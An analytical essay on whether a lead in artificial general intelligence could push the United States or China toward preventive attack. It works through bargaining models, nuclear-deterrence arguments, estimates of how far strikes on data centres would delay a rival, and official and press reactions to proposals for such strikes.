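In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Delaney breaks the MAIM argument into three premises and estimates the probability of each, given that the earlier ones hold. He assumes that the United States is the leader and China is the saboteur.

| Premise | Main reasons for | Main reasons against | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence | China watches American AI closely and would probably have months or years to notice the danger | Nuclear deterrence is hard to overcome, and many influential people in China doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence | 70% |
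| China then delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | China would not trust the United States to respect its sovereignty | China would fear escalation, might hope to catch up, and would have no clear point at which to act | 60% |
| The United States backs down and does not risk a world war | The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Washington might think China was bluffing, or continue in protected data centres | 60% |

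Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. This is Delaney's estimate of the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months, not the chance of war. His figures also imply a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to back down. That outcome is more dangerous, but it need not mean war, since the sabotage could consist entirely of cyberattacks and the Americans might simply carry on.

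The estimates are one researcher's guesses, and they depend on one another. Delaney notes that China would be less likely to attempt sabotage if it expected the United States to escalate. He also thinks attacks on data centres would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

### Adding the cost of subordination to the model

The simple bargaining model leaves out the outcomes that people who fear an AGI-armed rival have in mind, such as the loss of their government or their country's independence. If subordination costs the state a further s in every period after the first, peace is worth:

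(1 − δ) + δ · (max(p′ − d, 0) − s)

In the earlier example of two nuclear powers (δ = 0.9, p = 0.5, d = 0.45 and p′ = 0), peace was worth 0.10 to the state and attacking was worth 0.05. If subordination reduces the state's payoff by 0.1 per period, the value of peace falls to 0.01 and the state attacks. It attacks whenever the loss from subordination exceeds about 0.056 per period, which is only about an eighth of the loss from war (d).

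A state may now attack even when its losses from war would exceed its chance of winning. With d = 0.6, attacking is worth −0.10, but the state will still attack if it would lose more than about 0.22 per period under subordination.

This version assumes that a state which attacks and loses escapes subordination. It might well suffer the same fate as if it had waited, or a worse one. If defeat also brings subordination from the second period on, the results are different:

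| Assumption | Attack now | Best peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra cost of subordination | 0.05 | 0.10 | Peace |
| Subordination costs 0.1, but only after peace | 0.05 | 0.01 | Attack |
| Subordination costs 0.1 after peace or defeat | 0.005 | 0.01 | Peace |
| Subordination costs 0.2 after peace or defeat | −0.04 | −0.08 | Attack |

Fear of subordination still makes war more likely, but the tipping point doubles to about 0.11. A government deciding whether to attack would have to ask whether a failed attack would leave it any better off than waiting. In excerpts from a report on preventive attack, published by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, RAND researchers came to a similar conclusion. Leaders might risk an attack if they expected a decisive and irreversible shift in favour of enemies bent on their destruction, but they would also have to believe that force could stop the shift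 without starting a general war "that could guarantee the same fate".

### The spy plane and an AGI lead compared

The contrast with past crises is clearest in the case of the spy plane in 2001:

| | Spy plane, 2001 | Crisis over an AGI lead |
|---|---|---|
| What do the two sides demand? | An apology, the crew and the plane | That the leader stop, slow down or share its most advanced work |
| What can they hand back? | 24 people and an aircraft | Very little that would settle the matter |
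| What does waiting do? | It gives diplomats time to agree on wording | It may widen the lead |
| Does the crisis need an incident? | Yes, the collision | No, steady progress might be enough |
| Could an apology help? | Yes, it freed the crew | Only with a side issue, such as exposed sabotage |

The second row is probably the most important. Once China released the crew, it could not easily take them back. But a government can restart an AI project after pausing it, or keep a copy of stolen software it returns. Concessions in an AGI crisis would therefore mostly be promises, though inspections might make them easier to believe.

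Waiting would make an AGI crisis more dangerous only if the laggard believed that the gap would grow and that it would soon be unable to do anything about it. The lead could instead shrink if progress slowed or China stole the best American models. China might also learn that AI was less useful in war than it had feared.

The lack of an incident could also make a crisis less likely. In 2001 both governments knew within hours that they had a dispute. Delaney points out that the United States could increase its computing power gradually, without ever giving China an obvious moment to intervene. One of his readers expected even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research is a clear enough threshold, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. They note that no rival has brought down the American power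 grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never specified exactly what would provoke a nuclear response.

Comparing an AGI crisis with the spy-plane crisis also makes it easy to argue that the two are different in kind. The American plans of 1960–64 are a much closer match. Kennedy wanted China to give up its nuclear programme, no incident had started the problem, and no apology could have solved it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves cite those plans as an example of what fear of a rival's growth can lead governments to consider. An AGI crisis would therefore be the first open crisis between the two countries with this motive, but the motive has appeared in their relations before. The new elements would be the expectation of a permanent lead and the possibility that it would end nuclear deterrence.

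### Does a different kind of crisis mean a likely war?

Even if the peaceful end of the spy plane crisis is weak evidence about how an AGI crisis would end, discounting it gives no positive reason to expect war. A forecaster would have to rely more on cases in which leaders did fear decline, and those had mixed results. China and the United States fought in Korea but avoided war over Taiwan in the 1950s, and the United States did not attack China's nuclear programme.

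The premises can also lead to responses other than an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which both countries suffer equally if AGI goes catastrophically wrong. Because the catastrophe would be as bad for a country that waits as for one that races, it doesn't affect the choice between the two, and each country races even when it expects to lose by doing so. A Lowy Institute article also uses the word "preemption" for this situation, to mean launching an unsafe AGI before the rival does rather than attacking the rival.

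Katzke and Futerman think the same fears could produce mutual restraint. In their "trust dilemma", each country prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. The payoffs are only illustrative, and the result depends on how bad they assume a race to be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) extends their idea with a model of how bad a race must be before a moratorium is in each country's own interest.

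An attack requires more beliefs than racing or restraint. A government would have to believe all five steps in the argument, and also that an attack would work and would not lead to a ruinous war. If the five steps were independent and a government had an 80 per cent chance of accepting each, the chance of it accepting all five would be about a third. The real chance is probably higher, because the steps are connected. A leader who became convinced that AI was rapidly improving itself would find it easier to believe that the lead was decisive and permanent.

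Timing could also break the chain. Progress has to be fast enough that the laggard cannot catch up, but slow enough that it can notice and respond. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months or years would allow this. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that the decisive phase might last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections are longer. If Abecassis is right, the laggard might have to attack well before it had clear evidence of danger, when an attack would be hardest to justify.

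There is a little evidence that beliefs about AGI affect what people are willing to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to an apparent AGI. Those who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures, though a more aggressive response is not necessarily an attack.

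Rendall and colleagues think the United States or China might risk nuclear war to keep a nuclear-armed rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI was visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop such a rival from doing something that looks harmless. Burdette and Demelash consider a preventive war unlikely in absolute terms, but they think a state is more likely to start one to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop another state from getting it.

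## The case that an AGI lead would not bring preventive war

The case for a different kind of crisis depends heavily on its first claim, that AGI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage. A country that loses the race but can still destroy its rival's cities has much less to fear, and the rival has a strong reason not to push it too far. Fearon, who explained why a declining state might choose to attack, thinks an AGI race between nuclear powers would end this way.

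### Why nuclear deterrence might survive AGI

Before nuclear weapons, Fearon writes in his chapter for Perry World House, a state usually had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A state with second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and destroy the attacker's cities in reply, can destroy those cities even while losing on the battlefield. Fearon gives several reasons to think that no country with AGI could escape that threat, whether by a surprise attack or a nearly perfect defence, and gain what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly.

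Fearon first considers cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. These systems are already largely air-gapped, meaning they are physically separated from outside networks so that no one can hack into them remotely, and governments that feared AGI could make the separation more thorough. Some links have to stay open because submarines and mobile launchers receive orders by radio, but Fearon thinks strong encryption and random code tables printed on paper could protect these links. Any loss of communications would also probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim restored contact.

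Randomisation also limits what intelligence can achieve. If a general privately flips a coin to choose a line of attack, even a superintelligent AI cannot predict the choice, because it lacks detailed enough information about the coin. Missiles that change course at random on the way to their targets are unpredictable for the same reason.

A disarming strike would also require an enormous amount of information. The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons and destroy them all at about the same time, while the defender put out decoys. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from the many sensors needed may be impossible for any computer.

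Finally, nobody can fully test such an attack in advance. AGI can improve at chess or protein design by checking its answers, but a strike on another country's whole nuclear force happens once, and thousands of uncertain steps have to go right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country keeps 100 nuclear weapons in separate places and an attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. The attacker then has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 per cent per weapon, that chance rises to 90 per cent, leaving about one chance in ten that at least one weapon survives. Without a full test, the attacker could not know whether its chance per weapon was 99 or 99.9 per cent.

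The same arithmetic shows a weakness in treating the surprise attack and the defence separately. A missile defence that stopped nine out of ten surviving weapons, combined with the 99 per cent attack, would give the attacker the same 90 per cent chance of escaping retaliation. An AGI-armed state might therefore get fairly close to a strategic monopoly with two imperfect systems.

Fearon argues that a country facing better missile defences could deliver nuclear weapons by other means. It could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or hide weapons on the seabed or in remote orbits. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence. If AGI made submarines easy to detect in the oceans, a country could move its missile submarines into a large lake, out of reach of enemy navies.

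He admits that he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers who control nuclear weapons. But if an AI could do that, he doubts that nuclear deterrence would be among a country's five biggest problems.

Other writers agree with much of this. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) point out that nuclear weapons use old, simple technology that gives hackers little to exploit, though they are unsure whether AGI could disarm a nuclear power. Even Delaney, who takes a decisive advantage seriously as a possibility, expects that dozens of warheads might remain usable if tiny drones tried to block missile launchers with small explosions. Two researchers whom Rodriguez interviewed for the *80,000 Hours* podcast consider cyberattack the most plausible way to prevent retaliation. A command bunker 700 metres underground may be safe from missiles,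 but the networks connecting it to the weapons are more exposed.

### The comparison with North Korea

Fearon uses North Korea to show how little a lead in wealth and ordinary military power achieves against a nuclear state. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the US population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but has been unable to make the Kim regime stop developing its own.

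He compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side tends to win. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. Kim Jong Un cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him, so a threat to remove him is hard to carry out.

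China has far more warheads than North Korea, and its leaders would care as much about their survival as North Korea's do. If the United States used AGI to demand that they give up power or surrender part of the country, they could answer with a nuclear threat that Washington would have to take seriously. American leaders could do the same if China had the lead. On this reasoning, neither country needs to start a war to avoid subjugation, because it can already resist with nuclear threats.

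But North Korea's experience shows only that a rich and well-armed state cannot easily dictate to a poor one whose nuclear weapons are safe. Fearon has to rely on his technical arguments for the claim that those weapons would stay safe against AGI. He also accepts that AGI could help a country seize territory that its nuclear-armed opponent did not consider vital. Taiwan therefore remains exposed to a shift in power, and China and the United States could still fight over it.

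Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that a lead would be decisive even in conventional war. In 1940 Germany conquered France with a brilliant plan, but its army could have been surrounded if the French and British generals had understood the plan sooner. An AGI could perhaps find the best plan available, but carrying it out would still be a gamble. Drones in Ukraine have led both sides to develop jammers and nets, and Weisiger expects any successful AGI weapon to prompt similar countermeasures. He also notes that a lack of military power was not why the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq.

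Manufacturing, training and organisation would also slow the leader down. An AGI might design a superb drone swarm in an afternoon, but people or robots would still have to build it and learn to use it. Fearon thinks the countries that reorganise their defence industries best may gain more than the first country to develop AGI.

### What the argument leaves open

Weisiger concludes that preventive conflict over AGI should be unlikely, as long as policymakers share his view of AGI's limits. They may not, and Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same volume as Fearon, warns that leaders' beliefs will matter more than the facts. A government that wrongly expected a rival to neutralise its nuclear forces could still attack.

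A state can also suffer a great deal without being conquered. Delaney lists undermining second-strike capability as only one of three routes to a decisive advantage, alongside new weapons and faster economic growth than the rest of the world. A country whose economy grew many times faster than its rivals' could buy influence with the rivals' allies and control the technology the rivals depended on. Goldstein and Salib also expect the country leading in AGI to win proxy wars, because a nuclear threat is only believable when the stakes are high enough. They think a United States that lost the race could still defend its own territory, but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

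A government might also fear losing power if a rival could use AGI to turn its people against it. Fearon considers it fanciful that AGI could persuade whole populations on demand, but he expects it to make propaganda more effective and to spread distrust. The leaders of a one-party state could find that frightening. Nuclear weapons offer little protection against such interference, since it may be unclear when an attack took place or who was responsible.

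These possibilities weaken the comparison with North Korea, because China's leaders would hardly be content to survive as a poor and isolated country. Fearon's earlier theory allows for a state to go to war to avoid a peace like that, even if it has no fear of invasion. Still, governments usually try to manage economic decline and foreign propaganda without risking a nuclear war. In the bargaining model, Fearon's argument implies a smaller cost of subordination (s) than people who expect a strategic monopoly assume.

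The countermeasures that keep deterrence working could be dangerous. Goldstein and Salib describe "dead hand" systems that would launch missiles automatically unless someone regularly cancelled the order. A president worried about assassination by drone might give more officers the power to launch. A weaker state could threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil and wreck the world's climate. All three would increase the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch.

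Fearon recognises this danger, and thinks war is more likely to begin in a crisis, with each side fearing that the other is about to strike, than with a deliberate first strike. A war that began in that kind of crisis would be preemptive by Levy's definitions. So even if Fearon is right that an AGI lead gives little reason for preventive war, the race could make nuclear war more likely.

Governments might also be too slow to restore deterrence. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the US Navy's newest class of missile submarine. Construction of the first one formally began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031, and the Navy plans to use the class until late in the century. If AGI compressed a decade of research into a year, an adversary might find a way to track these submarines long before the Navy could replace them. Some of Fearon's countermeasures,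 such as decoys and smuggled bombs, would be much quicker but are among the hardest for a rival to monitor.

### The RAND study and the likely attacker

Burdette and Demelash also expect war to be unlikely, though for broader reasons than nuclear deterrence. They published a working paper in May 2025 and later a final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. According to the passages that Clark quotes, they think the pressure to attack depends mainly on four variables:

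1. What kind of shift in power leaders expect. Pressure is highest if they expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, quickly and for good. If AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind may think it can catch up.
2. How well the various preventive strategies would work.
3. What those strategies would cost.
4. Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. This includes the fear that a stronger rival will make excessive demands without going to war.

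Most discussion of AGI is about the first and fourth variables, which make up the motive. The second and third are more like the reasons the United States did not attack China's nuclear programme in 1964.

Burdette and Demelash concluded from three scenarios that war is unlikely and that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The second finding was about preventive war in the working paper, but in the final version it is about preventive attacks, which can stop short of war. Both findings are judgements without stated probabilities.

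The finding about monopolies changes who the likely attacker is. Delaney's estimates and Katzke and Futerman's warnings mostly concern China attacking the United States because China is losing. But a state with a monopoly to protect has already won, and at present that state would more probably be the United States. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has suggested strikes on Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching AGI first, according to OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026).

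The leader might be more willing to attack than the laggard. It would already have AGI, so it would know better what the technology could do, and it could use AGI to plan the attack and defend against retaliation. It would also be attacking a smaller and less advanced programme.

The bargaining model illustrates how much a better chance of winning matters. Suppose a state with a monopoly on AGI would win a war with probability 0.8 today, but only 0.5 once its rival had AGI too. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, the leader attacks if its losses from war (d) are below 0.70. A laggard that expects its chance of winning to fall from 0.5 to 0 attacks only if its losses are below 0.40. Even if subordination costs the laggard 0.2 per period, whether it waits or fights and loses, that limit rises only to 0.49. So the leader would accept a much more destructive war, although it has less to fear from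 waiting.

History suggests that leading states often hold back from preventive war. The United States was far ahead in 1949, when it let the Soviet Union end its nuclear monopoly, and in 1964, when it left China's nuclear programme alone. Both cases fit the two RAND findings fairly well, since the state with the better opportunity to attack did not take it.

The second half of the argument about past crises assumes that the side that is behind fears lasting subordination, so it needs amending if the leader is the likelier attacker. A leader that lost its monopoly would at first fall only to rough equality, which is much less frightening. It would have a preventive motive, but one closer to American fear of a Chinese bomb than to fear for national survival.

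### How much delay an attack would buy

An attack on an AI programme would be worthwhile only if it delayed the rival for long enough to change the outcome. Estimates of the delay are rough. One quantitative model of missile strikes on the United States or China puts it at about one to five years. The result depends on what the attacker destroys:

| Target | Effect | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| 50–90% of existing computing power | A short delay | New chips soon replace the old ones |
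| The factories that make advanced chips | A peak delay almost ten times as long | Works best early, while evidence of danger is weak |
| Both | A similar peak, but the strikes stay effective for longer | Several dozen heavily protected or distant targets |
| Both, then 90% of new computing power each month | The longest delay | An open-ended bombing campaign against a nuclear power |

None of these strategies delayed superintelligence by more than three years if the attack came in the last year before it would have arrived. By then most of the chips are already in place, and better algorithms keep reducing the number that developers need.

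The victim can also make up for its losses by concentrating its remaining computing power in its leading AI project, so a limited strike could speed up the project it was meant to stop. Suppose a country's leading AI company has a quarter of the national computing power. An attack destroys half the total, and the government then gives the company nine-tenths of what survives. The company now has 45 per cent of the original total, almost twice what it had before the attack.

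The estimates assume that the victim keeps building at the planned rate. Investors might not want to pay for data centres that an enemy is bombing, and the delay would then be longer unless the government stepped in. The model also covers only attacks on computing power. It leaves out, for example, the assassination of researchers, which Delaney includes among China's options.

China would find such an attack harder than the United States would. It has a much smaller share of the world's computing power, so the United States would have fewer targets to destroy. China is also less able to send conventional forces across the Pacific, and destroying Taiwan's chip factories would cut off some of its own supply. This supports RAND's finding about which country is more likely to attack.

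Even the number of targets is uncertain. According to the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hitting a few dozen well-chosen sites might be enough for a shorter delay, but a single data centre can have several buildings and power connections, and each may need its own missile.

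China has less drastic ways than war to counter an American lead in AI. Delaney suggests that it could slip malicious code into American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, and leave Washington unable to trust its own AI with military work. At the other extreme, a few nuclear explosions high above the United States could destroy electronics across the country and set AI back by years, but this would be a nuclear attack and would carry the same risk of retaliation as any other.

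*Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that better algorithms, better chips and methods for training AI across many sites will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. If developers also learned to stop cyberattacks and covert sabotage, a rival could threaten only missile strikes, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable. Burdette and Demelash nevertheless recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, because an attack that is unlikely to work is less tempting. The two views are compatible if leaders give up on attacking once missiles are their only option, but nobody can be sure that they would.

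### Seeing the threshold in time

Strikes on chip factories do the most damage early, when AGI may still look like speculation and well before anyone knows whether an attack is necessary. If a government waits for proof, much of the hardware will already be installed. The RAND essay adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war.

A laggard would have to recognise an AGI threshold it had never crossed. A leader with AGI of its own might find this easier, since it would know what to look for. But the American analysts who missed China's uranium route in 1964 were looking for a weapon their own country had built nearly 20 years earlier, and they still expected the test months later than it came.

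The delay caused by an attack also has to benefit the attacker. Setting the leader back three years could let a country that was one year behind take the lead, but only if the leader did not strike back at the attacker's data centres. If both sides lost most of their computing power, they might end up in roughly the same relative position, with far more reason to hate each other. The delay would be more valuable if the attacker could use it to negotiate limits on AI, but the bombing would make those negotiations harder.

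### The strikes on Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran used drones to attack three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026), a commentary from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, calls it the first documented military operation to deliberately target commercial data centres.

The attack makes strikes on AI infrastructure harder to dismiss as science fiction. UNIDIR notes that large data centres can be the size of small cities, so they are difficult to hide and extremely expensive to protect from physical attack. Their owners plan for hackers and natural disasters but have not equipped them for war. Armed forces increasingly rely on the same commercial computing as civilians, so other governments may consider these sites legitimate targets.

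But this was not a preventive war over AI. The fighting had already begun, so Iran did not have to decide whether attacking data centres was worth starting a war. No public information shows whether these three sites were supporting military operations, and nothing suggests that Iran was trying to keep the United States from reaching AGI. One of the five tests for a preventive motive is whether a state attacks the source of its rival's growth, but states can attack data centres for many other reasons.

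The data centres Iran struck were in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which have no nuclear weapons. An attack on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would carry a much greater risk of nuclear escalation. The Gulf strikes are therefore better evidence that data centres are vulnerable than that the United States or China would risk attacking each other's. They also suggest that a war over AI could spread, because American companies keep some of their computing power in countries that might want to stay neutral.

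### How small changes reverse the forecast

Doubts about whether an attack would work reduce p, the attacker's chance of winning, and in the bargaining model even a small reduction can change the result. In the earlier case of two nuclear powers, the declining state attacked when subordination cost it 0.1 per period, but only after peace. If p falls from 0.50 to 0.45, attacking is worth 0 and the state keeps the peace. Similar changes to the other numbers have the same effect:

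| Change | Attack now | Best peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (p = 0.50, d = 0.45, s = 0.10, δ = 0.90) | 0.05 | 0.01 | Attack |
| Chance of winning falls to 0.45 | 0 | 0.01 | Peace |
| Losses from war rise to 0.50 | 0 | 0.01 | Peace |
| Cost of subordination falls to 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.055 | Peace |
| The state becomes less patient (δ = 0.85) | 0.05 | 0.065 | Peace |

The decision changes when p, the government's estimate of its chances, crosses 0.46. To predict the decision, a forecaster would have to know p to within about four percentage points. Nobody does, and the government itself may not have a settled view. The one-to-five-year range for the delay is far too wide to determine p that precisely.

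These numbers are close to the tipping point, and the model is much less sensitive elsewhere. If subordination meant a loss of 0.5 per period, peace would be worth −0.35 and the state would attack unless its chance of winning was 0.10 or less. If subordination meant no loss, the state would attack only if its chance of winning was above 0.55. People who confidently predict war over AGI are therefore mostly confident that subordination would be terrible and that fighting would prevent it. Those who confidently predict peace tend to trust nuclear deterrence to prevent subordination and to make an attack too damaging for the attacker.

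Fearon has good arguments that an AGI lead would not bring preventive war as long as both countries keep nuclear forces that can survive an attack. These arguments justify thinking that a deliberate preventive war is unlikely, but not that its probability is close to zero. Leaders might judge the same evidence differently, and a leader with a monopoly on AGI might expect to win with losses that today's nuclear powers would never accept.

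## What Washington and Beijing believe about an AGI lead

A preventive motive depends on what leaders think an AGI lead could do, whereas the dispute over nuclear deterrence is about what it could actually do. A government has a reason to attack if it expects a lasting loss, even wrongly, but not if it fails to see a real loss coming.

In his chapter for Perry World House, Karl Mueller divides the path to war into two steps. Competition over AI must first make leaders more interested in using force, out of fear or overconfidence. Deterrence must then fail because those leaders decide that force would help. He argues that decision-makers' expectations matter more for stability than the speed of progress towards AGI or its real consequences.

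Fearon lists four capabilities that enthusiasts think AGI could give its owner: weapons and cyberattacks that no other state could resist, defences that would stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and propaganda that could reshape a rival's politics. He has good reasons to doubt the nuclear defences and the propaganda, but they would reassure a government only if its leaders accepted them.

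Leaders may have no firm view. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume, thinks the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is dangerous because developers who rush cut corners. He also warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

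In the bargaining model, a laggard may attack without being certain that it would otherwise be subordinated. In the earlier example of two nuclear powers (δ = 0.9, p = 0.5, d = 0.45 and p′ = 0), suppose subordination would cost the laggard 0.5 per period, whether it waited or fought and lost. The laggard attacks if it thinks subordination is more than about 22 per cent likely. If subordination would cost only 0.2 per period, the threshold rises to about 56 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a suspicion could be enough to prompt an attack if the feared outcome were bad enough.

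### China's aims and China's fears

Most of the evidence suggests that AGI is not the main goal of China's AI policy. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, considers four interpretations of how far China is pursuing AGI and concludes that its approach is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be.

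Kyle Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology, and that achieving AGI is not their goal. American Affairs likewise contrasts the American idea of a sprint to AGI with the way influential people in China discuss the technology. The Wire China calls the story of a two-country race to AGI "powerful, yet misleading".

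Official Chinese statements mostly fit this description. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. When Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, the state news agency Xinhua put two of his themes in its headline, 自立自强 (self-reliance and self-strengthening) and 突出应用导向 (an emphasis on applications). A government with these aims wants to use AI in its factories and hospitals and to build it without American parts.

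There is also evidence to the contrary. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The term can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task, so the instruction may have been less ambitious than it sounds in English. Chan acknowledges that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI.

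Some Chinese scientists want the state to go much further. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is one of the Chinese organisations cited in SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025). In 2023 its director, Zhu Songchun, proposed to China's main political advisory body that the country treat AGI as a modern 两弹一星 ("two bombs, one satellite"), the programme that produced China's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. Zhu was asking for a national effort like the one Mao ordered in 1955, which suggests that he did not think China was already making one.

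However, a preventive motive depends on what China fears, and this evidence is mostly about what it wants to build. A government with little interest in AGI today could still panic if it thought the United States was about to get it. Delaney thought Chinese leaders would probably come to fear an American monopoly on superintelligence as it drew near, so their calm in 2026 does not prove him wrong.

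Still, China's priorities are some evidence of what it fears. Leaders who expect AI to gain value by spreading slowly through the economy have less reason to fear coming second. Mueller suggests that Beijing might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first and expecting China to make better use of it. Beijing would then want to steal American research, which an attack could destroy. He adds that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control an AGI owned by a private company.

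Public statements are weak evidence of private fear, though, because a government worried about falling behind would gain little by saying so. Fear can also grow quickly, as Moscow's fear of the Chinese bomb did between 1964 and 1969.

### American talk of dominance

American officials speak much more openly about winning than Chinese officials do. In January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Six months later, the administration's AI Action Plan called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

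Language about dominance does not by itself show that the administration thinks second place would be permanent or unbearable. A president can want dominance for profit or prestige. The administration also has a National Energy Dominance Council, and few people would take that as a sign that it fears subordination to a rival's oil industry.

Other documents come closer to stating the fear. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, examined how such a project could work and how it could fail. People in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner brought it to a wider audience in June 2024.

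In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equivalent to a million of the world's best programmers. Some senators have therefore heard the argument, but the testimony does not show that they accept it.

Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential to a rival that already feels insecure. But he thinks the US government can do little about this, because companies and individuals have a louder voice and a strong incentive to attract investment by exaggerating. Executives' fundraising claims could therefore frighten Beijing more than official statements do.

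### Stokes's proposals and the headlines

*Superpowers and AGI* became news in September 2026 because of Stokes's proposals in case China got ahead. In his executive summary for CNAS, which does not mention bombing, he recommends that officials rehearse a crisis in which China is close to AGI, to learn when and how Washington might intervene. He also wants the government to track progress towards AGI, open diplomatic channels on the subject, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

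Press accounts focus on another part of his argument. According to The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), Stokes wants Washington to consider diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and physical force, including strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before it is finished. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions".

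But Stokes also calls bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. At an online event, he said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should work out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. Newspapers that wrote "urged to consider" therefore described his position fairly. The claim in the AI-generated entry published by the OECD that CNAS "proposes" strikes is overstated.

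Stokes's reasoning about power gives little support to a preventive attack. He argues that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because its owner would have to turn it into wealth and influence at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes be unworkable. His plan to copy Chinese AGI also assumes that a country in second place could catch up, although he doubts that American intelligence agencies are organised for that kind of theft. If the United States could catch up within a few years, it would have little reason to risk a nuclear war.

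He can still recommend planning for a case he considers unlikely, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff did with China's nuclear facilities in 1963. His proposal is therefore evidence that the option has entered public debate in Washington, but not that the US government fears lasting subordination. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that it would be extremely reckless to attack data centres because of how China "might or might not" use them.

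### How Chinese commentators reacted

Chinese commentators mostly discussed the threat of an American attack. The news site Guancha called the idea of such an attack reckless in a commentary that Sina and the Chinese-language site 华侨网 carried. The commentary acknowledged that a think tank's report is not government policy, but complained that openly discussing such strikes poisons the atmosphere. It also repeated China's official position that humans must keep control of military AI. Another item on Sina, featuring Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, attributed the talk of strikes to American anxiety in its headline.

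The harshest reply came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper Global Times. According to 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Hu wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war and respond by hitting American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States. He also wanted China to keep strengthening its nuclear arsenal, which he called its final trump card. He said his aim was to prevent a war by deterring such an attack.

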